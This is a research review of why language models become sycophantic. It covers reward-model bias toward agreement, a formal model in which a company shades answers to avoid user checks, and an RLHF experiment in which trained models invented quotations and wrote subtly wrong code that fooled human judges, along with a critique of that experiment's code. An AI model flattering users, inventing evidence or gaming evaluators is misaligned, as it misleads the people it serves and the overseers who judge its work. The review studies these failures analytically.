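There is better evidence that any preference for agreement has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 people consulted a chatbot on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the choice the person was leaning towards. For a chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic, the difference was 59 points, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly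 less willing to use it again, although that result was statistically weak. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as people want.

Naveed and Fain's results fit this, because their two sycophantic versions scored no better than the model's default behaviour. A fixed bonus c for each agreeing answer is therefore too simple. An assistant can agree to different degrees, and the bonus may level off or turn negative as agreement becomes excessive.

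### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for a positive B. Raters may favour the answer that feels more supportive of the user even when they do not share the user's misconception, or they may share it and favour the answer that matches it. Raters should be most likely to share the misconception when they wrote the prompt themselves. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF on ratings from prompt writers produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than RLHF on independent ratings.

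The effect could be large. Suppose the writer of a false claim gives it p = 0.9, as does one independent rater in five, and the other independent raters give it p = 0.1. With c = 0, the writer's ratings produce a tilt of 0.8 toward agreement. The independent raters together choose agreement 39% of the time, a tilt of about −0.5. The same answers would then train an assistant to agree with the claim if the writer rated them, but to correct it if the independent raters did.

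Confirming the conjecture would not show that mistaken belief is the cause. Writers may also enjoy agreement more than outsiders do, because a correction calls their own judgment into question, and this would raise c along with p. Experimenters could test this by telling both groups the truth before they rate, since any difference that remained would have to come from a taste for agreement.

An indirect comparison gives no sign that people favour sycophantic answers more when the conflict is their own. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, both in hypothetical conflicts and in their own. But the two figures come from separate studies with different designs, and the answers were about how people had behaved, which is seldom a matter of plain fact.

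### Raters under strain

Evaluators may also share a bias unrelated to the user's beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that paid raters under sustained distress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. In their example, raters make 20% of their choices under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer. That answer's overall chance of winning might then rise from 50% to 53%. This corresponds to a difference in learned reward of 0.12. By the formula for penalized training, a validating style that the base policy used 30% of the time would reach 33% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 10.

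Collecting more ratings would not remove the shift, because averaging only cancels errors in opposite directions. If raters with the same employer and workload also make similar errors, the average is less precise than the number of raters suggests. For example, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, the average from 1,000 raters is only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters.

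Unlike a preference for agreement, a bias of this kind would reward validation even when the user has claimed nothing, and it should appear mainly on prompts about distress, loneliness or loss. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis with a plan for an audit, but have not measured it. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and safety labellers, not from people who compare answers.

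### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from the SycophancyEval tests in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers after instructing the model to support the user and 64 after instructing it to put factual accuracy first. They scored all 128 answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

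The average agreeing answer outscored the average correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models tested, although the largest had over fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest.

So the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. If rewards did not vary within each group, strong pressure would push agreement toward 100% on prompts with a positive tilt and toward 0% on the rest. The overall rate would then approach 30–40%, regardless of the base policy. An assistant that initially agreed with 20% of false claims would become more sycophantic, but one that started at 60% would become less so. Overall sycophancy could therefore rise or fall when a third of prompts have a positive tilt.

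Part of the measured tilt may come from style rather than agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two instructions probably changed the style of the answers too, and that reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging or assertive tone. They did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no real misconception, such as one in which the user asks "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue.

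The team then tested whether tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, which had supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

The experiment tests whether agreement moves in the predicted direction, but not how far it moves. Best-of-N depends on the order of the rewards, not the size of the differences between them, and the team did not use the tilt, the base rate and β to calculate how far agreement should move. The direction was also fairly safe to predict, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The prediction could still have failed, since the answers came from another model and extreme rewards can reverse the sign, so the result shows that average tilt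 is informative in practice. But no human rated anything in the experiment, so the step from evaluators' bias to reward tilt rests on the theorem.

The team also examined a published model that other developers had trained with PPO from the same starting point. It agreed with users more often than the version before RLHF. This setup is closer to how companies train assistants, but this comparison also shows only that sycophancy rose.

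### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops training from increasing agreement and otherwise changes as little as possible. Among all policies that agree with the user's false claim no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one closest to the ordinary result of RLHF, as measured by KL divergence. There is exactly one, and training finds it if it subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer, where

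λ = max( 0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀) ).

Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, and the penalty divides them by the same factor. If rewards do not vary within each group, λ is the tilt. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities among agreeing answers or among corrections, so the assistant keeps whatever else it has learned about writing a good answer of either kind. The penalty also does not remove sycophancy that was already in the base policy, so a base policy that agrees with 30% of false claims will still do so afterwards.

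Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so the paper also derives a single penalty that holds average agreement at the base rate. It tests neither version. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

The difficulty is recognising agreement. An assistant can endorse a claim by implication or by leaving out the facts against it, and training will favour any form of endorsement that the detector misses. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten in the example with a base rate of 30% and a tilt of 1. With a penalty of 1, agreement after training is 33% at β = 1, which is close to the target. At β = 3 it is 55%, and the detector misses most of these agreeing answers.

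The penalty also applies only to prompts where the user's claim is false, so the developers need a way to know which claims are false. If they penalized agreement with every claim, they would train the assistant to contradict users who are right.

One way around this is to check whether the user's opinion changed the answer. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from separate scores for 89 behaviours, including sycophancy. To score sycophancy, a grader compared each answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. In the test task, the model rated a piece of writing or a mathematical solution after the user had said they liked or disliked it.

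Gaebler and colleagues used the reward to select answers and fine-tuned three open models on them. A heavier penalty on sycophancy made the models' ratings depend much less on what the user had said. This was also true when the models rated arguments, which were not part of the training. Some dependence remained even with a large penalty. Gaebler and colleagues attribute part of it to imprecise grading, since training can still select a more sycophantic answer if the grader underestimates its sycophancy.

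Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports replacing human ratings with explicit rules or oversight by another model, to avoid inheriting raters' biases. Gaebler and colleagues' results suggest that this will not always work. They had language models rank answers by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy, and estimated how much each behaviour affected the rankings. Sycophancy lowered an answer's ranking with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, made almost no difference with Alibaba's Qwen3, and raised the ranking with Google's Gemma 3.

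## A user who checks surprising answers more often

Removing the reward for agreement from training might not stop an assistant from telling users what they already believe. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, derive sycophancy in a setting where nobody rewards agreement. A company advertises what its model does best, such as answering 96% of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly. A user with a tax question learns little from that figure. The company wants the user to conclude that the model is as reliable on taxes as advertised, but the user has to judge this from the answer and perhaps from checking it.

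### The setting

The question has a numerical answer θ, and the user already has a belief about it, which they have conveyed in the prompt. Cheng and Reshidi assume that this prior belief is a normal (Gaussian) distribution and that it is well calibrated. The model receives a piece of evidence, which is θ plus normal noise. Precision means one divided by the variance, so noisier evidence has lower precision. An honest model starts from the user's expected value and moves toward its evidence by the fraction

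w = precision of the evidence / (precision of the prior + precision of the evidence).

This weight is β in the paper. A model as precise as advertised has weight w_H, and the actual model has a lower weight w_L on this topic. The user does not know which of the two models they are using.

Suppose the user expects 0 and the evidence points to 2. The less reliable model's honest estimate is 1 if w_L = 0.5, and the more reliable model's is 1.8 if w_H = 0.9. In this setting, an answer further from what the user expected is therefore a sign of reliability.

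Let t be the distance from the user's expected value to the model's honest estimate, and y the distance from the expected value to the answer the model gives. An answer is sycophantic if |y| < |t| and exaggerated if |y| > |t|. An answer close to the user's expected value is therefore not sycophantic if the model's honest estimate is at least as close.

Before any question arrives, the company chooses a rule that turns t into y, and the user knows this rule. The rule may stretch or shrink estimates but not change their order. Lang and colleagues showed that an evaluator who knows the policy and reasons ideally is not misled on average. Here, however, the user is unsure whether the weaker model is answering, and the company gains by making the two models harder to tell apart.

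After reading an answer, the user checks it with probability α(|y|), and a check reveals θ. The company maximizes the user's expected log-odds that the model is the one advertised. Cheng and Reshidi justify this objective by imagining a user who gathers evidence over many questions and leaves once the evidence is convincing enough.

### The three-part loss

Maximizing those log-odds is the same as minimizing

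loss = KL(reports ‖ advertised reports) + D₀ · E[α(|y|)] + E[α(|y|) · (y − t)²] / (2v_H),

where E is an average over the weaker model's reports.

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the weaker model's reports and that of the advertised model. It measures how much the answers alone reveal about which model produced them, even if the user never checks.

The second term is the cost of being less precise. When the user checks, even an honest answer from the weaker model tends to be further from the truth than the advertised model's would be. The average loss of log-odds per check is

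D₀ = ½ [ρ − 1 − ln ρ], with ρ = (1 − w_L) / (1 − w_H).

The third term is the penalty for distortion. Moving an answer away from the honest estimate tends to move it away from the truth, and a check exposes that error. Here v_H is the variance that remains in the advertised model's estimate, so the penalty is larger when the advertised model is very precise.

The loss has no term for whether the user likes the answer, and there is no positive reward tilt, which Shapira and colleagues need for sycophancy.

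### Why honest answers are never optimal

Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honest reporting optimal. The penalty for slightly distorting an answer is proportional to the square of the distortion, while the benefit of looking more like the advertised model is proportional to the distortion. Small distortions are therefore worthwhile unless the risk of a check exactly cancels the benefit for every possible answer. This is impossible because, as answers become more surprising, the ratio of their probability under the advertised model to their probability under the honest weaker model grows without limit, while the penalty when an honest answer is checked is only D₀.

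The direction of the distortion depends on how the user checks. If they check every answer with the same probability a, the best rule multiplies every honest estimate by a single factor k, which is always above 1 and solves

1/k − (w_L / w_H) · k = a · w_L / (1 − w_H) · (k − 1).

In our own worked example, the prior has precision 1, the model's evidence has precision 1 and the advertised model's evidence has precision 9, so w_L = 0.5 and w_H = 0.9. The model's honest estimates have a variance of 0.5, and the advertised model's have a variance of 0.9. If the user never checks, the company can make the two distributions identical by multiplying each of the model's honest estimates by √(0.9 / 0.5), or about 1.34.

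| Share of answers the user checks | Best factor k |
|---|---|
| None | 1.34 |
| 25% | 1.17 |
| 50% | 1.11 |
| All | 1.07 |

More checking brings the reports closer to honesty but never all the way. With certain checking, an honest estimate of 1 becomes 1.07.

The company gains very little from exaggerating. Without checks, honest reporting lowers the log-odds by only 0.07 per answer, and exaggeration recovers all of that. If every answer is checked, exaggerating by 7% reduces the loss by about 0.015. By comparison, each check of an honest answer lowers the log-odds by D₀ = 1.20, which is equivalent to dividing the odds by 3.3. Honesty can be very nearly optimal even if a theorem shows that it is never exactly optimal. The model leaves out any disadvantage of distorting answers, and even a small one could cancel the incentive to exaggerate.

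### How a rising chance of a check pulls answers inward

The large cost of a check matters more once the company can influence how often users check. If users tend to accept answers they expected and check those that surprise them, an answer close to what the user already believes is less likely to be checked.

Cheng and Reshidi combine the first two terms of the loss into a new target. Apart from the distortion term, the company now wants its reports to follow the advertised model's distribution with each answer y reweighted by

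exp(−D₀ · α(|y|)).

In the worked case, exp(−1.20) is 0.30, so an answer the user would certainly check gets 30% of the weight of an equally common answer they would never check. Suppose the user never checks answers within 0.5 of the user's expected value and checks all others with some fixed probability. The weaker model's honest estimates fall within that range 52% of the time. The table shows how often the target's answers do.

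| Chance of a check beyond 0.5 | Share of target within 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 48% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 100% | 69% |

In the first two rows, honest reporting gives too many answers near the user's belief. In the last two it gives too few, and the company gains by moving some answers toward it. The switch occurs when the jump in the chance of a check reaches about 40 percentage points. Cheng and Reshidi prove that whenever the target puts more weight than honest reporting on some interval around the user's belief, every optimal rule is sycophantic for some answers. They assume a smooth checking rule, but one that rises steeply around 0.5 gives almost the same shares. A user who checks surprising answers only slightly more often may still face exaggeration.

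A second calculation shows how far single answers move. As the advertised model approaches perfect precision, the company's problem reduces to choosing, for each t, the y that minimizes

α(|y|) · [v_L + (y − t)²],

where v_L, the variance left in the weaker model's own estimate, is 0.5 in the worked case. Let the user check 20% of answers that match their belief, and 20 percentage points more for each unit of surprise. An honest estimate of 1 then costs 0.40 · 0.5 = 0.200. Reporting 0.86 instead lowers the chance of a check to 37% and adds only 0.02 to the bracket, for a cost of 0.193, which is the minimum. The best report for an honest estimate of 0.5 is 0.29, and for an estimate of 2 it is 1.91. The pull is strongest, in proportion, on mild disagreement.

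Cheng and Reshidi prove a general version of this. For any range of estimates over which the chance of a check keeps rising, every optimal rule is sycophantic throughout that range if the advertised precision is high enough.

The paper's own numerical example has w_L = 0.3, w_H = 0.97 and a chance of a check that climbs quickly from zero and levels off at 25%. The optimal rule is sycophantic for about 85% of estimates. It exaggerates the rest because further surprise hardly raises the chance of a check once that chance has levelled off. These weights imply that the advertised evidence is about 75 times as precise as the evidence the model really has. Sycophancy can therefore be widespread in this formal model, but the example shows this only for a product that falls very far short of its advertising.

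### Whether users should check this way

An ideal reasoner who only wanted an accurate estimate might check unsurprising answers more often than surprising ones, even though the reverse seems natural. If both kinds of model report honestly, a surprising answer is more likely to come from the precise, advertised model. In the worked case, with even odds at the start, an answer that repeats the user's expected value has a 43% chance of coming from the advertised model, and an answer 2 units away has an 82% chance.

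Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprising answers more often is rational if the stakes rise with surprise faster than the remaining uncertainty falls. For example, an employee might be blamed for an error only if an answer led them to depart from standard practice. The results assume that users check this way, whether or not it is rational, but the paper offers no measurements of how users check.

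### Earlier models of conformity

Economists had already studied why people slant their reports to someone who will judge them. The direction of the slant depends on what the evaluator can see.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, models a worker whose firm relies on a supervisor's subjective evaluation, and the blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model plainly. The supervisor never sees the truth and has only their own rough estimate of it. To encourage effort, the supervisor has to pay the worker for coming close to that estimate. A worker who can find out what the supervisor thinks then gains by reporting it, so reports shift toward the supervisor's opinion. This resembles training on a rater who shares the user's misconception, because the rater's own belief is the measure of correctness.

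*Why Yes Men* objects that a supervisor in this position should hide their opinion until they receive the report, whereas real supervisors tend to announce it. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that conformity need not follow, because a suitably designed contract can secure both effort and honest reports.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of news, described earlier, readers cannot see how good an outlet is. Suppose the outlet reports either A or B, and readers correctly expect A to be true 80% of the time. A perfect outlet reports A 80% of the time. An honest outlet that is right only 70% of the time reports A 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 62% of the time. Reporting A more often makes the weaker outlet look more like the perfect one, so it slants its reports toward what readers expect.

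Cheng and Reshidi use the same logic of imitation but reach the opposite result when checking is constant. The weaker source disagrees with the audience too often when there are two possible answers, but stays too close to the audience's belief when giving a numerical estimate. Researchers could test for this difference, which a theory of reputation predicts, by measuring sycophancy on both yes-or-no questions and requests for a number.

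In *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), the evaluator sees both the expert's report and the actual outcome, but not the expert's ability. In the paper's two-outcome example, an expert who is right 70% of the time and receives evidence against an outcome with an 80% prior should still think it 63% likely. The expert's best chance of looking able is therefore to predict the expected outcome and withhold the contrary evidence. In the paper's main examples, experts who do not know their own ability also shift their forecasts toward what is expected, because an extreme forecast that fails looks like the result of noise.

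Experts who know their own ability may do the reverse. If the evaluator expects them to report their best estimate, they gain by exaggerating it, because more capable experts have more extreme estimates. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, similarly find that when only they know how accurate their information is, people may defy instructions in order to appear capable.

In these reputational models, the evaluator's chance of learning the truth does not depend on the expert's report. Cheng and Reshidi add that dependence, and without it the company in their model would never flatter.

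### What the model predicts about topics

Cheng and Reshidi say that their explanation can account for differences in sycophancy between topics, and that other explanations were not designed to. In their model, sycophancy depends on how precise the user's prior is, how precise the AI model is on the topic and how precise the company says it is.

Sycophancy becomes rarer as the model's actual precision approaches either extreme. Near the advertised level, the company has little imprecision to hide. Near zero, honest estimates approach the user's belief, and the company has to spread them out to resemble the advertised model's estimates. A larger gap between actual and advertised precision can therefore mean more sycophancy or less, depending on which of the two changed. This makes the theory hard to refute by simply ranking topics.

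When the advertised precision is high enough, answers should move further toward the user's belief on topics where the ratio (1 − w_L) / w_L is larger, meaning that the model's remaining uncertainty is larger relative to the spread of its honest answers. This comparison scales distances by that spread and assumes that users check equally often at each scaled distance.

Cheng and Reshidi first cite evidence from *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025). *PARROT* tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects, with and without a statement in which a self-described expert endorsed a wrong option. The table shows how often some of the models chose that option.

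| Subject | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Qwen 2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 0% | 9% | 43% | 97% |
| College mathematics | 2% | 14% | 89% | 98% |
| International law | 5% | 18% | 94% | 98% |
| Global facts | 9% | 22% | 98% | 100% |

The striking contrast between law and elementary mathematics comes from GPT-4's results. It nearly disappears when college mathematics replaces elementary mathematics, which suggests that difficulty matters more than subject. Results also vary far more between models than between subjects.

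For the most robust models, the figures mostly count wrong answers the models also give without the expert's statement, rather than deference. GPT-5 chose the endorsed option 47 times, but 35 of those times it had given the same wrong answer without the statement. Only 12 of its 1,302 answers changed to the endorsed option. Variation between subjects in GPT-5's column may therefore reflect which questions it gets wrong.

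Celebi and colleagues suggest that models conform more where they are less certain, which is a simpler explanation than a concern for reputation. Some conformity is reasonable, since anyone unsure of an answer should give some weight to an expert. Cheng and Reshidi count only the movement beyond what the evidence warrants, but a follow rate does not separate this from warranted movement. The wording of the expert's statement also differed by subject, so a practising attorney vouched for the legal answers while someone who had "extensively researched this topic" vouched for the global facts.

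Cheng and Reshidi also cite *When Large Language Models contradict humans?* (Ranaldi and Pucci, 2023) for the finding that sycophancy is stronger on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. In one version of the test, GPT-4's answers matched the user's stated political view 93% of the time and philosophical view 87% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the stronger models mostly rejected wrong suggestions.

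The theory does not easily explain the high agreement on opinions. It assumes that a check reveals the truth, but many political questions have no agreed truth. If users cannot check such answers, the model predicts exaggeration, which would push answers away from the user's view. The agreement needs some other cause, such as raters preferring answers they agree with or a tendency to match the persona in the prompt.

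A result in the same paper fits better. In mathematical word problems, models often accepted a suggested answer that was off by one but rejected a wildly wrong one. A rule that shifts answers toward the user's view only when the disagreement is mild would produce this pattern. So would a failure to notice small errors, and Ranaldi and Pucci found that models were much less likely to accept wrong suggestions on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

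Later work gives mixed support for the idea that sycophancy varies by topic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares topics within each level of question difficulty. Sycophancy was higher for people and biography, arts and entertainment, and sports, most clearly on easier questions, so difficulty cannot explain all the variation. Shah and Singh (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages and 33 topic categories. They found that sycophancy rose sharply in languages with little training data and described the rise as "topic-agnostic".

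Lower reliability in a language should have the same effect as lower reliability on a topic, so the theory could account for this rise. But it could equally have accounted for a fall, because sycophancy fades when actual precision gets low enough.

Unusually, the theory allows answers to move away from the user's view, as some did in *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026). Every model tested leaned toward the user on questions about personal conflicts, but on debate questions three Claude models leaned away from the user's view when the user phrased it as a question that conveyed strong commitment. Cheng and Reshidi's model could produce both results if users checked surprising answers more on one kind of question than on the other. However, nobody measured how users check answers to either kind of question, and it is at least as plausible that training against sycophancy went slightly too far.

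### Whether training could choose such a rule

Cheng and Reshidi argue that committing to a rule in advance fits how companies build assistants, because a company cannot consider each question as it arrives but can shape, during training, how the assistant turns evidence into answers. This supports their assumption about when the rule is chosen, but it does not show that any company makes such a choice.

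To choose the optimal rule deliberately, a company would need to know how precise its model is on each topic and how users' checking varies with how surprising an answer is. It would also have to train on the user's belief about reliability. None of the standard methods described earlier does this, and the comparisons they use don't include the company's advertising.

Training might still produce something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose users rate their own answers and lower the rating by 1 when they discover an error. On a topic where half of users' claims are false and the reward model cannot identify them, agreeing and disagreeing answers are equally likely to be wrong. If users check 60% of the answers that contradict them and 10% of those that agree, disagreeing answers lose 0.30 on average and agreeing answers lose 0.05. This tilts the reward toward agreement by 0.25,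 even though no user enjoys being agreed with. By the formula for penalized training, agreement would rise from 30% to 35% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 5.

The assumptions behind this example are restrictive. The tilt would vanish if confirming an answer raised its rating as much as finding an error lowered it. On topics where the reward model can recognise false claims, it would learn that corrections pass checks and agreement sometimes fails them, and would favour correction. Paid raters instructed to check every answer would not produce the tilt either.

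The example also reproduces only the half of the theory that explains why training would shade answers toward what the user expects. If the user checks all answers at the same rate, the example gives the model no incentive to exaggerate. To create one, evaluators would have to treat boldness as a sign of reliability and reward it.

Researchers could test both predictions by training two copies of a model to give numerical estimates to simulated users. One copy's users would check a fixed share of answers, while the other's would check mainly the surprising ones, and the users would otherwise be identical. Cheng and Reshidi's theory predicts that the first copy will exaggerate how far its estimates are from the user's belief and that the second will often understate the difference. If both copies stayed close to their honest estimates, the incentive would be too weak, or too different from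 what ratings capture, to explain the sycophancy of real assistants.

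## Time-limited human judges: an experiment and its failed replication

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing deceptive inflation in language models experimentally. Lang and colleagues call it the work most closely related to their own. The researchers trained two small models and had people judge the models' answers under a time limit, before and after training. People approved more of the answers after training, but hardly any more of the answers were correct. A second team later found faults in the training code, corrected them in one of the three settings, and found that accuracy rose in that setting.

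### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

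The reading model was Llama-2-7b and the programming model was Deepseek-Coder-7B. Both went through supervised fine-tuning and then PPO. The team tried two rewards for reading and one for programming:

- The task-specific reward model imitated people's ratings of arguments from an earlier debate experiment. Those raters had no time limit.
- The general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
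- For programming there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in APPS. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two people (0.63).

The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an answer. The team sampled 250 questions for each task and counted an answer as approved if the judge was more than 50% confident in it.

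### The rise in approval

| Setting | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false positive rate on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, judges became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong answer. Correctness barely changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points.

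Lang and colleagues' equation for right-or-wrong answers takes these figures further. Here J is correctness and J_obs is approval, so approval minus correctness is E⁺ − E⁻ (wrong answers accepted minus right answers rejected). The judges' error rate is E⁺ + E⁻. With the general reward, the difference rose by 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2 points and the sum by 7.4, so

change in E⁺ = (7.4 + 11.2) / 2 = 9.3 points,
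change in E⁻ = (7.4 − 11.2) / 2 = −1.9 points.

If correctness did not change in the other two settings, E⁺ rose by about 11 points with the task-specific reward and 14 points in programming, while E⁻ rose by about 5 points with the task-specific reward and stayed about the same in programming. All three settings therefore meet the definition of deceptive inflation, with the model before RLHF as the reference policy. There is little sign of overjustification, since a fall of 1.9 points in 250 questions could easily be chance.

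E⁺ rose by much less than the headline figure because it measures wrong answers as a share of all answers, and about half of the reading answers were right. The smaller number is the appropriate one for comparing this experiment with the theory.

Error rates rose for 71% of the readers under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one and 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result. People also kept trying, since readers used the full three minutes for both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049) because it comes from ten students.

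### How wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations with estimates of what open access would add to the British and Australian economies. A judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The untrained model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, and judges noticed. The trained model argued for the same option throughout, and its fallacies were harder to spot.

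The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also avoided the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Judges who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the judge found its error.

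Some of the other wrong programs may have been closer to correct. A program that fails one of 34 tests counts as wrong, as does one that fails them all, but a judge is more likely to accept the first. Wen and colleagues report pass rates for four pairs of wrong programs. The trained model's program passed fewer tests in two pairs and more in the other two. Average pass rates for wrong programs would show how much of the rise in false positives came from better but still imperfect code.

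As a control, the team trained both models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and false positives increased much less than before, so PPO alone does not produce the effect. But this reward ignored the reading model's arguments, which stayed unconvincing and often left judges unsure. A well-informed person would have rewarded good arguments as well as right answers, so the control does not show what training on such a person's feedback would do.

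Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model trained to sabotage code when a trigger appeared, but little better than chance on the RLHF model's programs. Perhaps the RLHF model had no internal sign of dishonesty to find. That would be consistent with deceptive inflation, which requires no intent, but one detector's failure is weak evidence for it.

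### Whose view shaped the training

In Lang and colleagues' theory, the model is trained on the choices of an evaluator who sees only part of what it does. Here the judges supplied none of the reward. Training maximized the score from a reward model or a pair of tests, and the judges' evaluations then showed whether the trained model also fooled people.

Time was the main limit on what the judges themselves could see, and Lang and colleagues' theory does not cover time limits. At 250 words a minute, a judge can read about a fifth of an average passage in three minutes. The programming task is closer to the theory, because a judge who runs three or four tests sees only those results, much as the evaluator in the terminal examples sees only the log. The reward also came from a similarly small number of tests.

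The most important detail of the reading task is how much information the reward model received. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, but not the passage. Few readers would have drawn a conclusion from this omission, because the same table also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it.

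### Faults in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) read the code to find out what each model had received. They had meant to build on the experiment, and at first they reproduced its training result, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The published model from before RLHF already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

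The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question. In the validation set, 86% did not. A perfect reader who had to guess on those questions would score about 57%, so accuracy could rise very little from its starting point of about 52%.

Neither reward model received any of the passage during PPO. The task-specific one had also learned from ratings without the passage, so it could only learn which arguments tend to sound right. The general one had learned from ordinary chat comparisons, but it also had no way to check answers against the story.

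The covariance identity from Shapira and colleagues implies that training raises correctness only if correct answers tend to earn more reward than wrong ones. A model that guesses is right only by luck, and a reward model without access to the passage has little basis for telling lucky guesses from unlucky ones. With these two faults, training will almost inevitably make the arguments more persuasive, by shifting them toward whatever the reward model scores highest, but correctness should stay about the same however strong the optimization pressure.

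The faults in the programming task were milder. The code limited both the problem descriptions and the model's programs to 384 tokens, which cut off roughly 30–35% of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model may have written dense code to save space, or complicated code to cover conditions it could not read. Either would be an innocent reason for unreadable programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

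### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. Llama-2-7b cannot process texts that long, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before answering instead of after, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to resemble the one in the earlier debate experiment.

| | Accuracy before PPO | Accuracy after PPO |
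|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% | about 50% |
| Corrected run | 49% | 72% |

Reward and accuracy now rose together. To isolate the effect of the full passage, the team kept the other changes but shortened the passage again for the model in training and removed it for the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the improvement.

This second run supports the critique less than it seems to. Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, had already disappeared in this run. But their summary attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. If it disappeared while the text was still missing, the new model or prompts must have mattered too. The new prompts describe a checker that marks which quotations occur in the story. If the checker was active in this run, the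 reward model had some indirect access to the passage.

Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than deceptive inflation, which does not require accuracy to fall. A model whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more convincing also inflates the evaluator's estimate. Accuracy originally fell by only about two points, so a result without that fall differs only slightly.

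The corrected run had no human judges, so nobody knows whether its remaining wrong answers were more convincing than before. Even if they were, there might be no deceptive inflation. Suppose judges accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% after, as in the original experiment with the general reward. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, E⁺ would still fall from 24% to 20%, because there would be fewer wrong answers to accept. Judges would be deceived less often overall, even though each wrong answer would be more likely to deceive them.

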